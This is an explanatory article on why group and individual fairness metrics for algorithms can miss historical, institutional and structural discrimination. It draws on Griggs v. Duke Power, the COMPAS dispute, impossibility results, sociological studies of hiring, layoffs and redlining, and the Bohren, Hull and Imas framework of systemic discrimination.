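# Why group and individual fairness metrics can miss historical, cultural and structural discrimination

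## What fairness metrics test

Fairness metrics are statistical conditions that researchers, companies and regulators use to check whether an algorithm treats people fairly when it helps decide who gets a job, a loan, medical care or bail. Most compare protected groups, whose members share a characteristic, such as race, sex or caste, on which discrimination is illegal or contested. A few compare individuals. Sociologists, philosophers and some computer scientists argue that a system can pass these tests and still carry forward discrimination that happened earlier, elsewhere, or when the records used in the tests were made.

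The facts behind the U.S. Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) are a simple example of the problem, which is older than the algorithms. Until July 1965, Duke Power openly discriminated by race at its Dan River power station in Draper, North Carolina. Black employees worked only in the Labor department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the plant's other four departments. In 1955, the company began requiring a high-school education for initial assignment to any department except Labor. When it ended its policy of racial discrimination in 1965, it extended that requirement to anyone who wanted to transfer out of Labor. A few months later, it let existing employees without a diploma qualify for a transfer by passing two general tests, but it set the pass marks near the national median for high-school graduates, so about half of all graduates would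 have failed.

Thirteen of the plant's 14 Black employees sued. The Court of Appeals found that the company had applied its standards to white and Black workers alike and without any racial purpose. The Supreme Court did not overturn that finding, but it ruled against the company on 8 March 1971. According to the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men, and the Court pointed to the inferior education that the plaintiffs had received in segregated schools. The company had also never seriously studied whether the work required a diploma. White employees hired before the diploma requirement were exempt from it, so the company's standards applied alike only to people who came under the requirement. The exempt employees continued to do the jobs well and win promotions, which was some evidence that a diploma was unnecessary.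 The requirement's effect is close to what sociologists call institutional discrimination, which is disadvantage that an organisation's rules produce even if nobody now applying them intends it.

The ruling established disparate impact in American employment law. Under this doctrine, a practice that is neutral on its face can be unlawful if it excludes a protected group at a substantially higher rate, whatever the employer intended. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". This wording, which is in the present statute, comes from a 1991 amendment quoted in the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*.

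The doctrine is now less secure. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion on the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law. The department concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers into racial discrimination, and that an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable or useful, or serves a valid business purpose. As Zheliabovskii (2026) points out in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, the opinion does not change the statute, and workers can still sue.

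### Scores, decisions and labels

An algorithm that screens people uses features, which are recorded facts about each person, such as a diploma, a test result or the number of previous arrests. From these it computes a score, S, usually an estimate of how likely some outcome is. A person or a fixed cut-off then turns the score into a decision, D, where D = 1 is the favourable decision. The outcome label, Y, is the recorded outcome that developers train the model to predict, such as a new arrest or a supervisor's rating. This record can differ from what it represents, since many crimes lead to no arrest. The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome (Y = 1).

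One invented example can illustrate all three of the main group metrics. A company gives 200 workers a six-month trial in a skilled job, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, and a supervisor records whether each worker did the job satisfactorily. Sixty workers in group A and 40 in group B did, so the base rates are 60 and 40 percent. The company wants a rule for screening future applicants, and it tests possible rules on these same 200 workers.

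### Demographic parity

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, holds when every group receives the favourable decision at the same rate. In symbols, with G for the group and the upright bar read as "given":

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

| Group | Workers | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| B | 100 | 50 | 50% |

An auditor can check demographic parity without knowing who would have done the job well, because the formula doesn't use the outcome label. Auditors often accept less than exact equality. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes the usual practice as computing one number and comparing it with a fixed threshold. One such threshold is the four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. For a diploma requirement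 applied to the men of North Carolina in 1960, that ratio would have been about 35 percent. Ferrara objects that a single number hides how noisy the estimate is for small groups. Dan River had 14 Black employees, so selecting one more or one fewer would change their selection rate by about seven percentage points.

Disparate impact overlaps with a failure of demographic parity but is not the same thing. An unequal rate is only the start of a legal case, and the employer may still justify it. A claim can also succeed when the final rates look fine. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), reproduced by FindLaw, an employer responded to a complaint about its promotion exam by saying that it had ultimately promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of white candidates. The Supreme Court held that this "bottom line" did not defeat the claim. Whether demographic parity holds therefore depends on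 which step of a process is counted as the decision.

### Equalised odds

Equalised odds holds when, among people with the same actual outcome, every group receives the favourable decision at the same rate:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

| Group | Satisfactory workers | Of these, selected | Unsatisfactory workers | Of these, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
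| A | 60 | 48 (80%) | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| B | 40 | 32 (80%) | 60 | 12 (20%) |

A capable worker has the same 80 percent chance of being selected in either group, so the company makes mistakes at the same rate in both. This is appealing because a higher error rate in one group would leave some of its members worse off than equally capable workers in the other, through no fault of their own. But the rule selects 56 people from group A and 44 from group B, which breaks demographic parity. When base rates differ, any rule that satisfies equalised odds does this unless it selects good and bad workers at the same rate, which would make it useless as a screen.

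### Calibration

Calibration holds when a given score corresponds to the same frequency of the outcome in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s

| Group | Workers scoring 0.8 | Of these, satisfactory | Workers scoring 0.3 | Of these, satisfactory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 48 (80%) | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| B | 20 | 16 (80%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |

Here the scores are also accurate as probabilities, so 80 percent of the people who score 0.8 turn out well. Unlike the other two metrics, calibration is a property of the score alone, and *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) stresses that it does not depend on any decision made afterwards. It therefore suits tools that provide a score to a judge or a doctor and leave the decision to them. If a score of 0.8 meant different things for groups A and B, anyone using the score would have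 a reason to treat the groups differently.

Calibration is also the easiest of the three to meet in practice. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) reports that a model is often calibrated by default if its training data contain enough features that predict group membership. However, early checks of the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, a tool for supervising people after a federal conviction in the United States, suggested that it was calibrated by race but not by gender.

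Suppose the company selects everyone who scores 0.8. It selects 48 of the 60 capable workers in group A and 16 of the 40 in group B. A capable worker in group B is half as likely to be selected as one in group A, even though the score is perfectly calibrated.

All three metrics compare group averages. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness, which instead compares pairs of people using a chosen similarity metric, a function that measures how different two people are for the purpose of a decision. It requires that their chances of that decision differ by no more than their difference on the metric (a Lipschitz condition).

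### The COMPAS dispute

The difference between calibration and equalised odds became a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica studied defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely to have been rated low-risk. The tool therefore failed equalised odds, and ProPublica concluded that it was biased.

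Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, responded with a different metric, predictive parity. Of the people rated high risk, about the same share reoffended in each group. Other critics of ProPublica replied that the scores were calibrated.

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 Black and white defendants scored in 2013 and 2014, and found that both sides had calculated correctly. The scores were approximately calibrated and met predictive parity at any cut-off of 4 or higher. However, error rates differed between the two groups across the full range of cut-offs, including 7, which some critics thought fairer than ProPublica's 4. Base rates also differed, with 51 percent of the Black defendants and 39 percent of the white defendants recorded as reoffending within two years.

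### Why the metrics conflict

Different base rates are enough to produce the conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved this for calibration, in the sense that scores are accurate probabilities within each group, together with a version of equalised odds for scores: people with the same outcome should have the same average score whichever group they belong to. The proof is short enough to run on the 200 workers. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the average score in a group must equal its base rate, so 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B. Let h be the average score of satisfactory workers and l the average score of unsatisfactory ones, and suppose that both are the same in the two groups. Then

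0.6h + 0.4l = 0.6 for group A

0.4h + 0.6l = 0.4 for group B

The only solution is h = 1 and l = 0, which is perfect prediction. Every satisfactory worker scores 1 and every unsatisfactory worker scores 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical, and imperfect scores could satisfy them. The conditions can therefore hold exactly only when prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions can hold approximately only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The result also applies when a person assigns the scores.

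This theorem concerns average scores. At one particular cut-off a calibrated score with many values can still give equal error rates, if its values happen to fall in the right places. Chouldechova proved a companion result that deals with cut-offs directly. It rests on an identity that holds for any yes-or-no classification:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders rated low risk. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of high-risk people who go on to reoffend, so predictive parity means equal PPV. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot also have the same FPR and the same FNR, unless the tool's high-risk ratings are never wrong. In Broward County, the base rates were 51 percent for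 Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. With equal PPV and equal FNR, those base rates would make the FPR for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. Much of the disparity ProPublica found would therefore have appeared in any imperfect tool that met Northpointe's standard on this population.

The gap in false positive rates can still cause harm. Chouldechova considers a court that gives a longer sentence to everyone rated high risk and a shorter one to everyone else. Among people who would not have reoffended, the difference in average sentence between the groups equals the difference between the two sentences multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the sentences are one and three years and the gap is 20 percentage points, Black defendants who would not have reoffended serve nearly five months more on average than comparable white defendants.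 The mathematics proves that somebody has to choose between the metrics but provides no basis for choosing.

The theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues takes the base rates as given. They state that they assume no particular process behind the outcome labels, features or group memberships, and that the theorem holds wherever these came from. That generality is a strength in a theorem, but the group metrics also ignore where their inputs came from. To compute any of them, an auditor needs a list of people with their group and some combination of score, decision and outcome label. The calculation does not take into account how those people came by their features or who recorded the labels.

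Suppose Duke Power had studied whether its diploma requirement predicted job performance, and had found that workers with diplomas did the job better than workers without, to the same degree in both races. The diploma would then have counted as a calibrated score. The company could probably have kept its rule, because the Supreme Court made clear that the law does not require employers to prefer less qualified applicants. The rule would still have failed demographic parity, but an unequal selection rate does not reveal whether segregated schools or something else caused it. The schools would have been just as segregated whatever the study found, so a test that uses only one decision and the data recorded for it may reveal little about discrimination.

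## Institutional and structural discrimination in sociology

Economists have traditionally explained discrimination by focusing on the person who makes a decision. In Gary Becker's theory of taste-based discrimination, an employer dislikes dealing with members of some group and will pay to avoid them. In the theory of statistical discrimination, developed by Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow, an employer has no such dislike but knows little about an applicant, so judges the applicant by the group's average. Both theories require an individual who discriminates, as the Harvard sociologist Mario Small pointed out in the American Economic Association interview *Rethinking racial discrimination* (2020). Neither theory would describe a personnel officer at Dan River who applied the diploma rule to everyone alike.

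Small and Pager (2020) made the argument at length in *Sociological Perspectives on Racial Discrimination*, which put six propositions to economists. Four are about institutional discrimination. It exists independently of taste-based and statistical discrimination. It can be organisational, when it comes from the practices of a company or agency, or legal, when it comes from the law. In either case, the decisions of the people now in charge may make no difference. It is also one way in which past discrimination has consequences today. The other two, about individuals, are that minor everyday discrimination can do serious harm and that researchers should study people's perceptions of discrimination in their own right.

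Small does not treat perceived discrimination as proof of discrimination. A Black family shown homes only in Black neighbourhoods cannot know what the estate agent would have shown a white family. But perceptions affect what people do. Someone who believes that certain companies always discriminate may not apply to them, and will then be missing from the records that an auditor uses to compute a fairness metric.

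"Discrimination" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. Pager and Shepherd (2008), in *The Sociology of Discrimination*, include both differential treatment, which means treating people unequally because of their race, and disparate impact, as in *Griggs*. Institutional discrimination can take either form. For example, a lending manual that marks down Black neighbourhoods makes differential treatment a written rule.

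### Hiring by referral

Small's own example is a company that recruits by asking its employees to recommend people. Suppose nobody there has any racial animus, but nearly all the employees are white. People are more likely to befriend others of their own race, a tendency sociologists call homophily, so most of the people the employees recommend are white too. The new hires then recommend their own friends.

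Suppose a company's employees recommend 90 white people and 10 Black people for jobs, in a town where 30 percent of qualified workers are Black. The company's screening algorithm selects one in five from each group, hiring 18 white people and 2 Black people. This meets demographic parity exactly, and it could also meet equalised odds and calibration, because all three metrics compare only the people who applied.

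Employers can have a good reason to hire through referrals. *Inequality's Economic and Social Roots* (2025) explains that it is hard to tell from applications who resembles a company's best workers, but their friends are likely to, because people tend to befriend others like themselves (homophily). But if one group starts with more jobs, its members can expect more referrals, which bring them still more jobs. Fernandez and Fernandez-Mateo describe two ways minorities can lose out. A company may have no minority employees to recommend anyone, or the ones it has may be reluctant to pass on information about good jobs.

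The evidence supports part of this account. In *Race and Networks in the Job Search Process*, Pedulla and Pager (2019) interviewed a national sample of American job seekers up to nine times over 18 months and analysed 13,643 applications from 1,389 Black and white participants. Comparing several applications from the same person allowed the researchers to separate the effect of a contact from the qualities of the applicant. Black and white job seekers were similarly likely to hear about jobs through people they knew, but hearing about a job this way raised the chance of an offer by about six percentage points for white job seekers and about three for Black job seekers.

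Part of the reason was where the contacts worked. When white job seekers applied for a job they had heard about through their network, they knew someone at the company 65 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for Black job seekers. Contacts also approached the employer for white applicants in 25 percent of cases and for Black applicants in 20 percent. However, all the network differences that Pedulla and Pager measured explained just under 20 percent of the gap in job offers on these applications. Direct discrimination by employers and network features that the survey missed could explain some of the rest.

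According to *The Dynamics of Referral Hiring and Racial Inequality*, which uses data from Brazil, companies are more likely to hire people of the founder's race and less likely to dismiss them, but both differences shrink as a company makes more hires.

### Layoffs by position or tenure

A company that has to cut staff can guard against favouritism by fixing a rule in advance. It might eliminate certain positions, or keep whoever has served longest. Kalev (2014), in *How You Downsize Is Who You Downsize*, studied how such rules changed the make-up of management at 327 private workplaces in the United States, each of which had at some point cut more than a tenth of its workforce. The data combined government staffing records for 1971 to 2002 with a survey about how each workplace had chosen whom to lay off. Kalev then compared each workplace with itself before and after the cuts. For an average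 workplace that chose by position, the estimates were:

| Managers | Share before layoffs | Share after layoffs |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 70.7% | 77% |
| White women | 20% | 15% |
| Black men and women | 4.4% | 3.7% |

White women lost a quarter of their share. Kalev's explanation is that companies had admitted women and minorities to management late, and mostly to support functions such as human resources and community outreach, which were the least stable jobs. One executive told Kalev that "our criteria of layoff are strictly based on colorblind stuff", meaning job titles.

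Tenure rules reduced the share of white women in management about as much as the other layoff rule did, but they had no measurable effect on the share of Black managers. Accounts of the study often omit this detail. For example, in a passage that the economics blog Conversable Economist quotes, Small and Pager report that diversity fell further under both rules, without saying that the tenure result applied only to white women. The study doesn't show that "last hired, first fired" prolonged the effects of past racial exclusion for Black managers, although it is a natural example of how a neutral rule could do so.

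When companies used individual performance evaluations to choose whom to lay off, the make-up of management hardly changed. This is surprising because other studies have found that white male raters tend to give women and minorities lower scores than white men who perform equally well. Kalev suggests that executives are more careful about discrimination when they have to justify each choice. Her explanation is partly a guess, since the data contain no evaluation scores, but another result fits it. Where an in-house legal department reviewed the layoffs, choosing by position no longer reduced the share of Black managers, although it still reduced the share of white women. Interviews with executives suggested that the reviews made them look at who was about to lose their job.

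Companies were not randomly assigned their layoff rules, so those that laid off managers by position may have differed from the others in ways that changed over time. Kalev looked for signs of this in the years before the layoffs and found none. If the estimates are right, applying a rule consistently can do more harm than letting managers use some judgement. Software that ranked managers by position would apply the rule perfectly and select the same people for layoffs.

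### Federal housing programmes

In 1933, when about half of American mortgage debt was in default, the federal government created the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) to refinance home loans. HOLC also graded neighbourhoods in many cities from A to D for lending risk and coloured the D areas red on its maps, hence the term "redlining". The standard grading form had a space for the percentage of Black residents. Faber (2020) notes in *We Built This* that a Black family's presence practically guaranteed a D.

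HOLC was temporary, but two much larger programmes followed. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insured mortgages, and the GI Bill, which helped veterans buy homes, together financed a third of privately owned housing between 1950 and 1960. Both largely excluded Black neighbourhoods. The FHA also promoted racial covenants, which barred Black families from buying homes in white areas. Owning a home became the main way for American families to build wealth, and by 2013 the median white household had $13 for every dollar the median Black household had.

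Two studies have tried to measure how much of today's pattern goes back to HOLC's appraisals. Daniel Aaronson, Daniel Hartley and Bhashkar Mazumder compared neighbourhoods with different HOLC grades. As Conversable Economist reports, D areas became more heavily Black than nearby C areas, and the gap grew until about 1970 or 1980 before narrowing. The same happened between C and B areas, even though almost no Black people had lived in either before the maps. Homeownership and house values also suffered in the lower-graded areas.

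Faber compared whole cities that HOLC appraised with those it did not. Both sets were about equally segregated in 1930, but by 2010 the appraised cities scored 12 points higher on the dissimilarity index, the percentage of one group that would have to move for both groups to be spread evenly. HOLC's guidelines called for appraising every city with more than 40,000 people, so its choice of cities was not random. The gap remained when Faber controlled for earlier differences between cities and used cases in which HOLC had not followed its guidelines.

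Historians disagree about whether the maps themselves did this. Amy Hillier argued in 2003 that lenders were already avoiding these neighbourhoods, that few people outside the government had access to the maps, and that HOLC had made most of its own loans before drawing them. More recently, the economic historian Price Fishback and colleagues examined loan records and found that HOLC lent widely to Black homeowners. They also found that the FHA had avoided Black neighbourhoods from the start, using its own methods, and that the maps barely changed where it insured mortgages. If they are right, the differences that Aaronson and colleagues and Faber attribute to HOLC must come at least partly from something else, such as the FHA or the conditions the appraisers were recording. The question is hard to settle because only one of the FHA's own maps, of Chicago, survives.

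Both sides of the dispute accept that a federal programme denied credit to Black neighbourhoods. They disagree about which agency caused the harm and how, which matters less for institutional discrimination than it may seem. But anyone who uses HOLC grades to measure past discrimination is relying on a disputed account of HOLC's role.

### How disadvantages accumulate

The same person can be affected by all three examples. A family that could not buy a house in 1950 had less wealth to pass on. The grandchildren may then apply for a mortgage with fewer assets, after shorter careers in less secure jobs.

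Small disadvantages can become large when they follow one another. Suppose there are five steps between a child and a secure career: getting into a good school, finishing it, hearing about a job, being hired and surviving a round of layoffs. At each step, the members of group B who reach it succeed at 90 percent of group A's rate, so every step would pass the four-fifths rule. Over all five, group B's success rate is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, of group A's. In practice, people who get past an unfair step may be unusually capable and do better at the next one, which would narrow the gap, while losing a job can damage a credit record and widen it.

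Pager and Shepherd point out that studies of lending discrimination usually compare applicants with similar assets and credit histories, although earlier discrimination may have affected both. Studies of employment do the same with work experience. Such a study may correctly find that a lender treated similar applicants alike, but it leaves out whatever caused the differences in assets and credit history. Comparing all applicants regardless of these differences would attribute the whole gap between groups to the lender, including the part that comes from other decisions. Economists have since proposed a formal measure of that part, which they call systemic discrimination.

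Expectations can add to the gap because people who expect employers to discriminate have less reason to acquire skills. Conversable Economist notes that an unprejudiced employer who hires only on skills and background will then get different results by race.

### Structural injustice

The philosopher Iris Marion Young used a broader idea, structural injustice, for harms that cannot be traced to any one rule. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she defined it as occurring when social processes put large groups of people under a lasting threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while giving others power or wide opportunities.

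Young's main example is Sandy, a single mother whose building is about to be redeveloped. Sandy works at a suburban shopping centre, and the flats she can afford are far from it, so she spends her savings on a car. She finds a flat, but the landlord wants a deposit of three months' rent, which she no longer has, so she faces homelessness. The developer, the landlord and the employer have all acted legally and by normal standards, and none has singled Sandy out.

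Institutional discrimination is easier to locate than structural injustice. Kalev could name the layoff rule, and a company could replace it. In Sandy's case, one landlord could waive one deposit and leave everyone else in her position at the same risk. The two can also affect different people, since institutional discrimination disadvantages a protected group, while structural injustice may threaten anyone who rents on a low wage. Young also concluded that people who take part in the processes that produce structural injustice share a duty to change them, even if they are not to blame for the result.

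One situation can involve both institutional and structural discrimination. Federal lending rules helped to segregate American cities, which was institutional discrimination. Those rules are gone, but segregation can continue structurally because families still choose homes near people like themselves and lenders still look at assets.

### The objection to "bias"

Many sociologists think "bias" is the wrong word for this kind of problem in an algorithm. *Conservative AI and social inequality* (Zajko, 2020) describes an argument on Twitter about a system that reconstructed faces from low-quality images and turned Barack Obama's face white. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, explained that machine-learning systems are biased when their data are biased. Hundreds of people joined in, some defending his technical explanation and others accusing him of ignoring scholars who had written about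 the wider problem for years.

Zajko objects that blaming the data can place the source of a problem outside AI, where developers need not deal with it. The word "bias" also suggests an error that someone could correct. The companies Kalev studied presumably had accurate records of who held which position and for how long. A developer could have searched those records for mistakes and found none, and the rule would still have removed a quarter of the white women from management.

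Zajko calls the usual approach conservative because it preserves the existing social order, whatever the developers' politics. For example, a developer who accepts the goal of reducing crime may build better tools for the police without asking whether the police make everyone safer. Zajko grants that parts of the existing order are worth keeping and that radical change can be dangerous, but objects to a default under which people must justify changing the order but not preserving it. This is a fair point about the burden of proof, but it gives little help in deciding which parts of society an engineer should try to change, or by what authority.

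Other sociologists have proposed research in response to this criticism. In *Toward a Sociology of Artificial Intelligence*, Joyce, Smith-Doerr and colleagues (2021) call for work on inequalities and structural change. *Fairness, Justice, and Social Inequality in Machine Learning*, a chapter posted on the preprint site SocArXiv, gives the metrics a larger role. It distinguishes technical fairness, which concerns unbiased predictions, from justice, which concerns who should get what. It also proposes that evaluations of fairness consider historical disadvantage and social origin, and that researchers study the unintended effects of algorithms and the preferences of the people concerned. On this view, a company could properly report that its predictions are unbiased, but it would need a separate argument that its decisions are just. Advocates of algorithmic reparation go further and want systems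 that make up for past harm.

### Can "structural" explain any disparity?

If discrimination needs neither a prejudiced person nor an identifiable rule, the word "structural" may seem to fit every disparity, especially when it is defined broadly. *Multilevel Racism and Discrimination and Cardiovascular Disease and Related Biopsychosocial Mechanisms*, a review of health research, defines structural racism as the totality of how society is organised to privilege white people, and treats it as the root of every other level of racism. It is hard to see what evidence could count against a cause defined so broadly. *The process of racial discrimination* is more specific about institutional discrimination, which it places in the policies and recurring practices of bodies such as schools and housing systems, at a level between individuals and society as a whole.

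Clair and Denis (2015) distinguish racial discrimination, which is unequal treatment, from racial inequality, which is unequal outcomes, and both from racism. Under these definitions, discrimination is one possible explanation for a disparity. A good institutional explanation should name a practice, show how it produces the disparity, and predict what would happen under a different practice. Kalev did this, predicting that both position and tenure rules would make management less diverse. The prediction about tenure failed for Black managers, which shows that a structural explanation can be tested and is more than another name for the disparity. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) identifies a class of economic models of discriminatory institutions, covering both social norms and the design of the institutions themselves.

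Referrals are a harder case. *Seeing Through Color Blindness* (2020) presents a model in which two groups have equal ability and start with equal employment, yet homophily alone can produce unequal hiring. A company's workforce may therefore be unequal even without past discrimination. Small would still call the company's referral system institutional discrimination because it lowers some people's chances, whatever anyone intends. Someone who reserves the word "discrimination" for wrongs would want to know more, such as whether the company could fill its jobs equally well in another way. The Court asked much the same question about the diploma requirement in *Griggs*.

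Removing a harmful practice does not always help, because individual decision-makers can change their behavior in response. Many American states and cities have stopped employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. The question seemed to be a neutral rule that harmed Black applicants, who are more likely to have a record. But in one study that Conversable Economist describes, these laws reduced employment among young, low-skilled Black men by 3.4 percentage points. Employers who could no longer ask probably began to use race to guess who had a record, which economists call statistical discrimination.

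## Which discrimination each group criterion can detect

Direct discrimination by an employer means treating applicants differently because of their group when they match on everything else the employer can see. An example is guessing from an applicant's race whether they have a criminal record. Economists can measure this kind of discrimination well with résumé audits, in which researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ only in a name suggesting the applicant's race or sex. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications to 9,220 job advertisements for new graduates in the United States. In management jobs, employers called back Black men, Black women, white women and Hispanic men 28 to 43 percent less often than otherwise identical white men.

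A résumé audit can't detect earlier discrimination that shaped applicants' résumés, because the researchers write the résumés themselves. If companies turn Black students away from internships, real Black applicants will later have less experience to list, but the fictitious ones will have as much as everyone else. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) proposes a framework that covers both this earlier discrimination and the employer's own. The framework also lets us say exactly what demographic parity and equalised odds can detect.

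### Three economists and one clinic

Bohren and colleagues introduce the framework with a hypothetical clinic. A nurse records each patient's medical history, and a doctor reads the file, talks to the patient and decides whether to recommend screening for bowel cancer. Three economists want to know whether the recommendations discriminate by race.

The first economist recruits Black and white patients and gives them identical files and scripts for talking to the doctor. The doctor recommends screening somewhat less often for the white patients, so the economist concludes that there is some discrimination against them.

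The second economist has the patients follow identical scripts with both the nurse and the doctor, but lets the nurse write the files. Now the doctor recommends screening slightly more often for the white patients, because the nurse describes the same history in more serious language when the patient is white. This economist concludes there is some discrimination against Black patients.

The third tests a representative sample of patients for cancer after the doctor has decided, and compares patients with the same cancer status. Among these, the doctor recommends screening much more often for the white patients. One reason is that Black patients are much less likely to know whether their parents or grandparents had cancer, since their families had less contact with doctors.

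The doctor seems to know that the nurse plays down Black patients' histories, and makes up for part of this. The first economist can observe only the doctor's correction. The economists reach different verdicts, though none is mistaken, because they count different patients as equally qualified for screening: those with the same file, the same history to report, or the same cancer status. Bohren and colleagues call this standard the reference qualification.

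### Direct, total and systemic discrimination

In the framework, the signal, S, is everything the decision-maker sees about a person apart from their group. It may be a single score, as in the formula for calibration, or a whole file. Y* is what the decision-maker would ideally know, such as whether a patient has cancer or how well an applicant would do the job. Y0 is the reference qualification, which the analyst chooses.

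Direct discrimination occurs when people from different groups have the same signal but get different decisions. Total discrimination is the whole gap between people from different groups who have the same reference qualification:

P(D = 1 | Y0 = y0, G = A) − P(D = 1 | Y0 = y0, G = B)

Systemic discrimination is the part of this gap that remains when the decision-maker applies the same rule to both groups. It comes from earlier decisions that affected the signal the decision-maker sees.

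Some invented numbers for the clinic show how the parts fit together. Suppose the nurse rates each patient's risk, and that patients with the same history get these ratings:

| Nurse's rating | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 40% |
| Medium | 40% | 30% |
| High | 40% | 30% |

The doctor recommends screening for white patients rated medium or high, but only for Black patients rated high. As a result, 80 percent of the white patients and 30 percent of the Black patients get a recommendation, so total discrimination is 50 percentage points. If the doctor used the white patients' rule for everyone, 60 percent of the Black patients would get a recommendation. The remaining 20-point gap is systemic, because it comes from the nurse's ratings, and the other 30 points are direct.

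If the doctor instead used the Black patients' rule for everyone, 40 percent of the white patients and 30 percent of the Black patients would get a recommendation. The systemic part of the gap would then be 10 points and the direct part 40. Bohren and colleagues allow either calculation, or the average of the two, so even with perfect data there may be more than one answer to how much of a gap is systemic.

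### From the reference qualification to the metrics

A decision is free of total discrimination if, at every level of the reference qualification,

P(D = 1 | Y0 = y0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y0 = y0, G = B)

This has the same form as two of the metrics, and different choices of Y0 produce them.

Suppose first that Y0 is a constant, so that everyone counts as equally qualified. The condition on Y0 then drops out, leaving P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B), which is demographic parity. Any gap between these two probabilities counts as discrimination, whatever its cause.

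If Y0 is Y* and the outcome label Y records Y* correctly, which it often does not, the formula becomes equalised odds. Under this choice of Y0, only gaps between people who would do the job equally well count as discrimination. Bohren and colleagues connect this choice with disparate impact because it allows for differences that business necessity can justify.

This version is hard to check against real decisions because a company never learns how well the applicants it rejected would have worked. David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull faced the same problem with bail, since a defendant who stays in jail cannot miss a court date. Courts assign defendants to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. The researchers used these differences to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

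In the last case, Y0 = S, only people with the same signal count as equally qualified, so total discrimination equals direct discrimination and the systemic component is zero. An algorithm that does not use group membership as an input passes this test automatically. If an algorithm does use it, a developer can change the group in each record, run the algorithm again and see which decisions change. Group metrics cannot replace this check, because a company can meet demographic parity by using a different cut-off for each group, which is direct discrimination on this definition.

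The definition of direct discrimination is also narrow. A lender who wants to avoid Black borrowers could reject everyone from certain neighbourhoods, Black or white. Applicants with the same signal, including the same address, would get the same answer, so this would not count as direct discrimination. Bohren and colleagues classify this deliberate use of a proxy as systemic discrimination, although many people would consider it direct.

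No choice of Y0 produces calibration, because total discrimination compares the decisions that equally qualified people receive, while calibration compares outcomes among people with the same score. Calibration is therefore compatible with a large amount of total discrimination, as in the earlier hiring example.

Calibration can remove one motive for direct discrimination, because an employer who sees only a calibrated score has no reason to engage in accurate statistical discrimination. An employer who dislikes a group can still discriminate against it.

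### A gap that equalised odds misses

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, of whom 500 are able at 18, meaning they could learn a certain job. A training programme reaches 400 of the able people in group A but only 200 in group B. Everyone who gets the training becomes job-ready, and nobody else does. In each group, 90 percent of the job-ready people hold a certificate, and a firm hires everyone who has one. It hires 360 people from group A and 180 from group B.

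The firm meets equalised odds exactly, because it hires 90 percent of the job-ready people in each group and nobody who isn't job-ready. It doesn't use group membership either. But it hires 72 percent of the people in group A who were able at 18, and 36 percent of those in group B.

Now change one thing. The training reaches 400 people in each group, but the examiners are biased and give certificates to 90 percent of the job-ready people in group A and 45 percent in group B. The firm again hires 360 and 180 people. Each cell in this table gives its hiring rate in group A and then in group B:

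| Reference qualification | People compared | Unequal training | Unequal certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Certificate holders | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Productivity | Job-ready people | 90%, 90% | 90%, 45% |
| Ability at 18 | People able at 18 | 72%, 36% | 72%, 36% |
| Constant | Everyone | 36%, 18% | 36%, 18% |

Bohren and colleagues call the examiners' bias informational systemic discrimination, because it distorts the evidence about people who could do the job equally well. They call unequal access to training technological systemic discrimination, because it changes how well people can do the job. Equalised odds can detect the informational kind but not the technological kind. The diploma requirement in *Griggs* involved at least the informational kind, since it excluded Black workers who could have done the better jobs.

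Demographic parity fails by the same amount in both cases. It shows a gap but does not show whether the gap arose in the training programme, in the examinations or at the firm. Nor does it show that anyone discriminated, because the figures would be the same if fewer people in group B had wanted to be trained.

The firm could also close the gap without helping anyone who had lost out. In the case of unequal training, suppose it ignored certificates in group B and hired 360 of the group's 1,000 people at random. It would then hire 36 percent of each group, satisfying demographic parity. But it would still hire only 36 percent of the people in group B who were able at 18, and only about 72 of its 360 recruits from group B would be job-ready, down from 180. Equalised odds would detect this, because the firm would hire 90 percent of the job-ready people in group A but only 36 percent of those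 in group B.

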